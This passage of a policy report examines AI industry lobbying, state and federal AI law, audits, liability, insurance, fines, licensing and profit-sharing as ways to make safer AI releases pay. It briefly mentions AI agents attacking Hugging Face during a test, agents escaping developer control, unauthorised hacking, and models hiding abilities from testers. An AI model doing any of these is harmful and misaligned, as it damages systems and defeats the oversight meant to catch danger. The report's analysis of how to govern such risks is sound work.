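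Both networks then mostly avoided the contested general elections, which received 5% of their direct spending, according to an Intercept analysis reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future did spend more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

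A winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Of the two networks, Public First, which supports regulation, spent more, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae. But opponents of regulation may need less money, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. If a bill has an even chance of getting past each of the House, the Senate and the president, it has a one-in-eight chance of becoming law. A supporter who makes one of those steps certain raises the chance only to one in four, while an opponent who wins at one step can usually stop the bill.

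Voters were much less enthusiastic about AI than the donors. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. This opposition may have more to do with electricity bills than with catastrophic risk. A politician could therefore satisfy many voters by making data centres pay for their own power, without requiring any developer to test a model for longer.

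### Governments that want the boom to continue

Estimates of how much AI contributes to US economic growth vary widely. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, attributed about 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending. Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, says this is probably the maximum, because it includes software and computers unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs puts the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

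The disagreement is mostly about imports, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. About three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is equipment, much of it made in Asia. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and imports all the equipment, only about $2.5 billion counts towards American GDP.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board try to correct for this in Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They estimate that AI-related spending accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That is about a third of growth, though they warn that their method rests on strong assumptions about what to count. The Commerce Department later raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because of AI-related consumption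 and investment, according to HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正*.

AI matters even more to the stock market. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related shares had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns between ChatGPT's launch and September 2025, according to EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026). That estimate depends on which companies count as AI-related. The Federal Reserve has firmer figures on who is exposed. At the end of 2025, American households held a record 33% of their wealth in shares, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A household with $300,000 of wealth, a third of it in shares, would lose $20,000 if shares fell by a fifth. Most households would lose less because share ownership is very unequal, but few presidents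 would want to be blamed for the fall.

The industry also appeals to the government's need for tax revenue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

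Officials have used several of these arguments against regulation. Trump and his advisers treated the growth figures as evidence of an economic revival that regulation must not impede. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said that differing state laws could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). AI's military uses make that lead more valuable to the government, although the government can still act against a supplier, as the Pentagon did when it banned Anthropic.

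It is hard to tell whether the growth figures changed anyone's mind. A president who wanted to beat China would have reason to oppose regulation even if AI added nothing to growth. And the same administration halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

Dependence on AI would probably matter most when a rule is expensive. Testing a model for another month would hardly affect GDP, but a rule that halved AI's contribution to growth would lower growth by almost 0.4 percentage points, based on the Federal Reserve economists' figures. A government might accept that loss after a disaster but refuse it while the danger was still uncertain.

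### Federal attempts to override state laws

The White House and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI (lawyers call this preemption). None of their proposals had become law by the end of November 2026.

| Date | Proposal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ban state AI laws for ten years | The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill |
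| December 2025 | An executive order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | Several steps had stalled by May 2026 |
| March 2026 | A White House framework that would stop states from regulating AI development | Congress did not enact it |
| June 2026 | A House draft freezing state rules on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced a bill with a narrower override in July |
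| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | One sponsor proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand |

Much of the industry supported a federal override of state AI laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that an affiliate of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule. CCIA argues that companies can't easily follow different definitions and requirements in 50 states. The complaint is reasonable, but a single federal rule could be strict or weak.

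The June draft would have exchanged some state powers over AI for federal ones. States would have lost control over how companies build AI systems, though not over how people use them. Large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both the audit requirement and the limits on states would have expired after three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to an override of that length because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

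The November proposal would turn the federal rule from a ceiling into a floor, which would let states set stricter rules. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, as California does, New York could still require a report within 72 hours. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who proposed the change, has published a summary but not the full text. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves its chances, but Trump could veto it.

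Opponents of state regulation did better in Colorado, without any new federal law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably had some effect, but the governor had already expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it.

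Connecticut's governor resisted the pressure. CCIA asked him to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, and he signed it anyway.

### California's auditing laws

OpenAI supported two California AI auditing laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. SB 813 sets criteria for a more select group of auditors with government credentials. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, but an audit may help a company reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI could therefore support both laws at little cost.

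California considered tougher rules in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, removed the state's power to sue over poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Legislators removed that bill's audit requirement before passing it.

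SB 1047 is the clearer case of influence, because Anthropic asked for a change and got it. OpenAI's support for the 2026 laws doesn't show that it shaped them, since it may have liked what legislators wrote. Newsom also gave his own reason for the 2024 veto, saying that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without considering whether anyone used the model in risky settings.

Some companies opposed even the 2026 laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports a warning from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. Newsom signed the laws anyway. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes two others he signed. One requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The other,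 which the business group CalChamber had opposed, limits employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

The auditing rules may still become stricter. Nine days after signing them, Newsom moved some deadlines up by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's safety laws. The options in his order include placing auditors inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

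### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the process.

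Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still claim to have kept its word. The June House draft would have required the auditor to have a licence.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Either man could be right, because the text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

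Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the companies that signed the accord will meet regularly to develop safety standards, which Congress or regulators could eventually adopt. If that happens, the companies will have written the first draft of their own regulation. Their engineers know what is technically possible, so the standards might work better than ones that officials wrote alone. But the companies might also leave out whatever would cost them most.

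Lobbying may have had little to do with the accord, even though the accord came at the end of the record quarter for lobbying. Trump already opposed mandatory rules, so the companies hardly needed to persuade him to accept voluntary ones.

### Why might a large company want regulation?

On the day Newsom signed the auditing laws, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Like Amodei, the company may want federal rules because it fears a disaster, or because they would bind its competitors too.

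A large company can also gain from a rule that hurts its smaller competitors more than it hurts the company itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). If audits and paperwork cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $80 billion of revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. If the smaller company closed and half its customers moved to the larger one, the larger company would gain $100 million of sales after spending $20 million on compliance.

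The federal proposals would avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. The June draft's main duties applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A company that wanted regulation mainly to hurt small rivals would have little reason to support these exemptions. But a developer just above the revenue threshold would still spend up to 4% of its revenue on the same audits, a share 160 times as large as the largest company's.

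A company's position on stricter state laws may reveal more about its motives. If it mainly wants to prevent disasters, it should be willing to accept a federal minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company that mainly wants to escape state rules will prefer a federal standard that states can't exceed, even a fairly demanding one. Some honest supporters of regulation would also prefer a single standard, because engineers who have to prepare a separate report for each state have less time to fix the model.

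## Which policies could make safer AI the more profitable choice?

In the invented example from earlier, a company worth $1.5 trillion can gain $20 billion by releasing a model six months early, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $50 trillion disaster. It expects to lose only $7.5 billion from that risk, so its expected net gain is $12.5 billion. A policy could change its decision by reducing the gain from early release or making the company pay for more of the harm, as long as the total effect exceeds $12.5 billion.

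A policy could also make the model less dangerous, which might make it unnecessary to delay the release. If better safeguards cut the added risk to 0.1%, society would expect to lose $50 billion from an early release, less than the $60 billion it would gain.

### Damages for disasters that could have happened

Tort law lets people sue someone who has injured them, even without a contract between them. A driver who expects to pay damages to anyone she hits has a reason to slow down. But victims of the $50 trillion disaster could collect at most the $1.5 trillion that the company already stands to lose, so even doubling the damages to $100 trillion wouldn't give it any more reason to be careful.

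In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does a small amount of damage that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's losses, to cover the catastrophe that the company risked. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and about $80 billion from the second, even counting only people alive today.

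In the invented example, the expected harm beyond the company's own worth is 0.5% of $48.5 trillion, or about $243 billion. Suppose an early release also has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident, in which the model breaks into a hospital's computers and does $200 million in damage. To make the company bear the whole risk, a court would have to award about $485 billion after that accident.

The jury wouldn't need to be very accurate. An award of $25 billion would be enough to make the company wait, because a 50% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $12.5 billion. But some disasters may come with little warning. If the chance of the smaller accident were below about 0.8%, even an award that took the whole company wouldn't make it wait.

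American law currently allows far less. Weil notes that courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's losses. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times those losses or more would be acceptable. After a $200 million accident, punitive damages would therefore be about $1.8 billion at most, so the company would still release the model.

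Weil also wants strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

The best objection to Weil's plan is that companies might prevent the small accidents but not reduce the large risk. A developer could block its agents from hospital networks, for example, without making them any less likely to escape its control. Weil concedes this in the forum discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. That is the right thing to measure, but jurors would have to settle a question that AI researchers still argue about.

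He replies that juries only have to be right on average. He also thinks regulators have a harder job, because they need to know both how dangerous a system is and how to make it safe. Other legal scholars see lawsuits as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Lawsuits and regulation can coexist if new regulations state that they don't replace the right to sue.

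Liability can also discourage useful products. Patents on medical implants fell by 35% after companies learned that their liability might increase, according to a study cited by the economist Joshua Gans in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). Yet using a separate model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), he finds that liability usually works better than restricting a technology in advance, though this depends on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits.

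### Asking a court to stop development

The nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

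The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and claims that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Much of its evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the suit cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI turns out disastrously. But a warning about AI in general doesn't prove that any particular model is dangerous. The nonprofits must also show that the companies have harmed them, and say they have had to divert resources from other work.

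A ban would remove the $20 billion gain, and none of the five companies could overtake the others by releasing a better model. But it would also block a new model that was more capable and much safer, and Chinese developers could continue as before.

Several states have asked for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users, seeking financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. OpenAI says policies should apply to the whole industry. That is a fair point, since an order against one company would send its customers to competitors.

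### Who will insure an AI developer?

Weil proposes combining liability with compulsory insurance. Before releasing a model, a developer would need enough insurance to cover the worst harm a regulator thought the model could do. A developer that believes its model is safe will ignore the threat of damages, but an insurer has a reason to check because its own money is at stake.

Suppose the law required $1 trillion of insurance. At a 0.5% risk, a fair premium would be $5 billion, so the company would still gain $7.5 billion by releasing early. But insurers usually charge extra for risks they can't measure, and a premium above $12.5 billion would make the company wait.

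Nobody sells such a policy. Weil said in 2024 that cover was usually limited to around $10 billion, and AI policies are far smaller. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. It would take a million of those policies to cover the disaster in the example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

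Many insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI. A business that loses this cover may ask its AI supplier to promise to pay instead. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses some promises to cover other parties' losses without limit, and that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

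With so little cover available, compulsory insurance could amount to a ban. Weil proposes setting the requirement low at first and raising it when companies show that they can buy more. Courts would deal with any larger risk through punitive damages.

Even a small insurance policy can improve safety, because insurers often test an AI system before deciding what to charge. David Sacks has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives against lawsuits if the company ignored a safety problem its own staff had reported. That would put the executives' own money at risk, which a fine on the company doesn't do.

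Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. If it did so for free, victims would get paid, but developers would have no more reason to be careful. The government could avoid this by charging each developer according to the risk it took, but then it would face the same problem as the insurers, since nobody knows the right price.

### Fines, and what an auditor can check

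Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If releasing a model early would add $12.5 billion to the company's profit, it would still gain $11 billion even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. The fine would have to exceed 25% of revenue to make the early release unprofitable.

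The Commission can go further and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. If the company made a fifth of its sales there and lost them all for a year, it would lose $10 billion. With the fine, the total would be $11.5 billion, which is almost enough to make the safer choice more profitable.

The fine works better for cheaper precautions. A company would save money by running a $300 million safety test if skipping it carried more than a 20% chance of a $1.5 billion fine. A regulator can also impose a fine before anyone gets hurt, whereas a company owes damages only after an accident.

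Someone still has to detect a company's violations, which is one reason for audit laws such as Illinois's. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, that the results match its published report, and that the right people approved the release. The auditor can also repeat some of the tests, or try to steal the model to check its security. But an auditor can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability just because testers failed to bring it out, or that the model will behave the same way outside of testing. A clean audit is therefore good evidence that a developer followed its procedures, but weaker evidence that those procedures are good enough.

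Auditors can be less honest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their measurements. The auditors became much more honest, and the factories polluted less. AI audits could work in the same way, although a judgement about a model is harder to check than a reading from a chimney.

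### When is it worth adopting AI slowly?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can replace an old technology with one that improves faster but might be harmful. If a disaster comes, some industries that have switched can't switch back. Waiting provides information, because the longer people go without a disaster, the less likely the technology is to be dangerous.

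If the technology suits every industry equally well, an industry should switch when:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are what the industry would produce this year with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is the immediate gain from switching to the new technology. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance of getting stuck. The rest is the value of everything the industry would then lose, where δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of output and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

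In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, μ starts at 20%, a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster, and half of the industries using it get stuck, so the risk is 0.5% in the first year. The damage ranges from one to five times output, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future by 4%. Under these assumptions, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula also gives the other dates in this table.

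| | New technology grows by 2.6% | New technology grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| The safest industry should switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| The most dangerous industry should switch | Year 43 | Year 59 |
| The most dangerous industry would switch if its companies chose | Year 31 | Year 40 |

In this version of the example, companies in the most dangerous industry switch too early because they bear less than half of the damage. Surprisingly, this industry should wait longer to adopt the better technology, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when output is growing quickly, a few years' delay loses little output compared with everything that comes later.

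The 59-year figure is sensitive to the discount rate, however. At a 4% discount rate, the formula counts a permanent loss as 500 times the first year's damage if growth is 3.8%, but only 71 times if growth is 2.6%.

A government could correct the timing by taxing each industry's use of the new technology. In the 2.6% case, the tax on the most dangerous industry would start at about 99% of what the technology produced there, which is close to a ban, and fall as the technology proved safe. A single tax rate for all industries works less well because it can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. If AI-generated disinformation is profitable for social media companies and terrible for democracy, those companies may adopt it before hospitals adopt something useful. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk industries use the technology freely and banning it in the others until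 a later date.

In their model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans shows that the conclusion can reverse if people learn mainly through use. A hospital may discover only after installing a system that it misreads one kind of scan. Faster adoption then reveals the harm sooner, and is easier to justify if the hospital can switch the system off again.

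Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether to allow an immediate release or only a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. They find that this works better than a tax, because the regulator can't see how risky developers believe a system to be. But a trial helps only if people can contain the system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could use them to do so.

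### Licences and waiting periods

With a licence requirement, a developer could not get the $20 billion until its model passed its tests. In November, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He would also let the authorities block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

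Licensing can save lives, but it can also lead to deaths by delaying useful products. Drug regulators have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them for a drug that kills patients but rarely for a cure that arrives a year late. If the hypothetical model would save 19,000 lives by arriving early, holding it back would be a mistake. One remedy is to license each use separately, so that hospitals could use the model while tests of its hacking abilities continued. This works only if the developer can stop other people from getting access.

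Strict rules can also drive companies away. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards for everyday errors increase investment in safety, but that demanding ones may slow adoption or make the model's supplier leave the market. Moving thousands of engineers and hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips abroad would be hard. A developer can more easily withhold products from a strict country, as Apple did when it delayed its AI features in Europe in 2024. A rule covering everything sold in the United States or Europe would be hard to escape without losing many customers. But it would do less about dangerous models that a company trained elsewhere and used only internally.

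Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Critics of his earlier proposals questioned whether tighter rules would give established companies more influence. That worry is reasonable for expensive licences, but a waiting period mostly slows the leaders, because small companies rarely have a much more capable model to hold back.

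Waiting also costs each company less if its rivals have to wait too. Suppose $14 billion of the company's $20 billion gain comes from customers it would take from rivals, and $6 billion from selling to other customers six months sooner. If a rule made all developers wait, the company would give up only $6 billion, less than the $7.5 billion it expects to lose by taking the risk, so it would have a selfish reason to support the rule. It could still gain $20 billion by breaking the rule while the others obeyed, so the rule needs enforcement.

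Investors may not mind a short delay, even if only one company delays. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to its next model. One day's trading can't show that investors liked the delay, and they might react differently if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

### Permission to slow down together

Developers could agree to delay releases without a new safety law, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and even a safety motive may not exempt them. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful.

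Congress could make an antitrust exception for agreements between AI companies about test results, security threats and release dates. The Defense Production Act already provides a similar exception by letting the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies and protecting those companies from antitrust claims. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

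Developers might use their meetings to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. The government could reduce that risk by banning any discussion of prices, sending an official to every meeting, publishing the agreements and letting the permission expire after a year or two.

Permission alone wouldn't make companies keep their word. In the example, each would still gain by releasing early while the others waited. To prevent this, each could deposit money with a third party and lose it if they cheated. A $13 billion deposit would outweigh the $12.5 billion advantage of releasing early, provided someone could detect the cheating.

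### Taking a share of the profits

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the pledge to share enormous profits in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). In their illustration, a company pays nothing until its annual profits reach 0.1% of world output, which is now about $120 billion. It then gives away 1% of its profits between that level and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%. A company that made $2 trillion in a year would give away about $171 billion.

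A promise like this costs little today, and the money could support people whose work AI had replaced. But a tax or pledge that takes the same share of all profits doesn't make the company in the example any more careful, because it reduces the company's possible losses and gains by the same proportion.

| Policy | Gain from releasing now | Company's expected loss | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
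| None | $20 billion | $7.5 billion | No |
| 25% tax on all profits | $15 billion | $5.6 billion | No |
| 50% tax on the extra profits, which lowers the company's value by 10% | $10 billion | $6.75 billion | No |
| Public research that cuts testing from six months to one | $3.3 billion | $7.5 billion | Yes |

A tax that falls mainly on the largest profits helps a little, as the third row shows, but it could help more in a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, four teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when winning is worth $2 trillion and losing is worth $1 trillion. If the winner had to give away $400 billion, they would choose 0.67, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 33%. This works only if the teams believe the winner will pay.

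OpenAI gives them a reason for doubt, because it limited its investors' profits in 2019 and removed the limit in 2025, when those profits looked much more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues want the promise to be a binding contract, which is better than a statement of intent. But a company that had become extremely rich could afford a long court case or persuade the other side to renegotiate. A tax is harder to escape, though companies can move profits to countries with lower rates. Governments can limit this by taxing sales where the customers live. In 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue to the government. That would raise useful money but take only $600 million from the $20 billion gain.

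### Paying for safety

Public money for safety research can change the company's decision without penalising anybody. In the last row of the table, better tests find the same problems in one month that the old ones found in six. Waiting now costs the company about $3.3 billion, less than its expected loss from the risk, so it waits even though no law requires it to. Research that made the model safer could also help, by reducing the danger to a level society would accept.

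Governments could pay companies directly for safety work, but a company might use the money for work it would have done anyway, such as training a model to follow instructions. Public money would achieve more if it went to research that customers don't pay for, such as ways to tell whether a model is hiding an ability from its testers.

With a prize, a funder avoids paying for failed research. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, to be paid only to companies that produced a suitable one. A government could similarly offer $1 billion for a test that reliably detects hidden abilities in AI models. To judge the entries, it could secretly train some models with a dangerous ability and some without, and see which test told them apart. The winning test might still miss an ability that a model had acquired in some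 other way, so the government could hold back part of the prize until the test had worked on several new generations of models.
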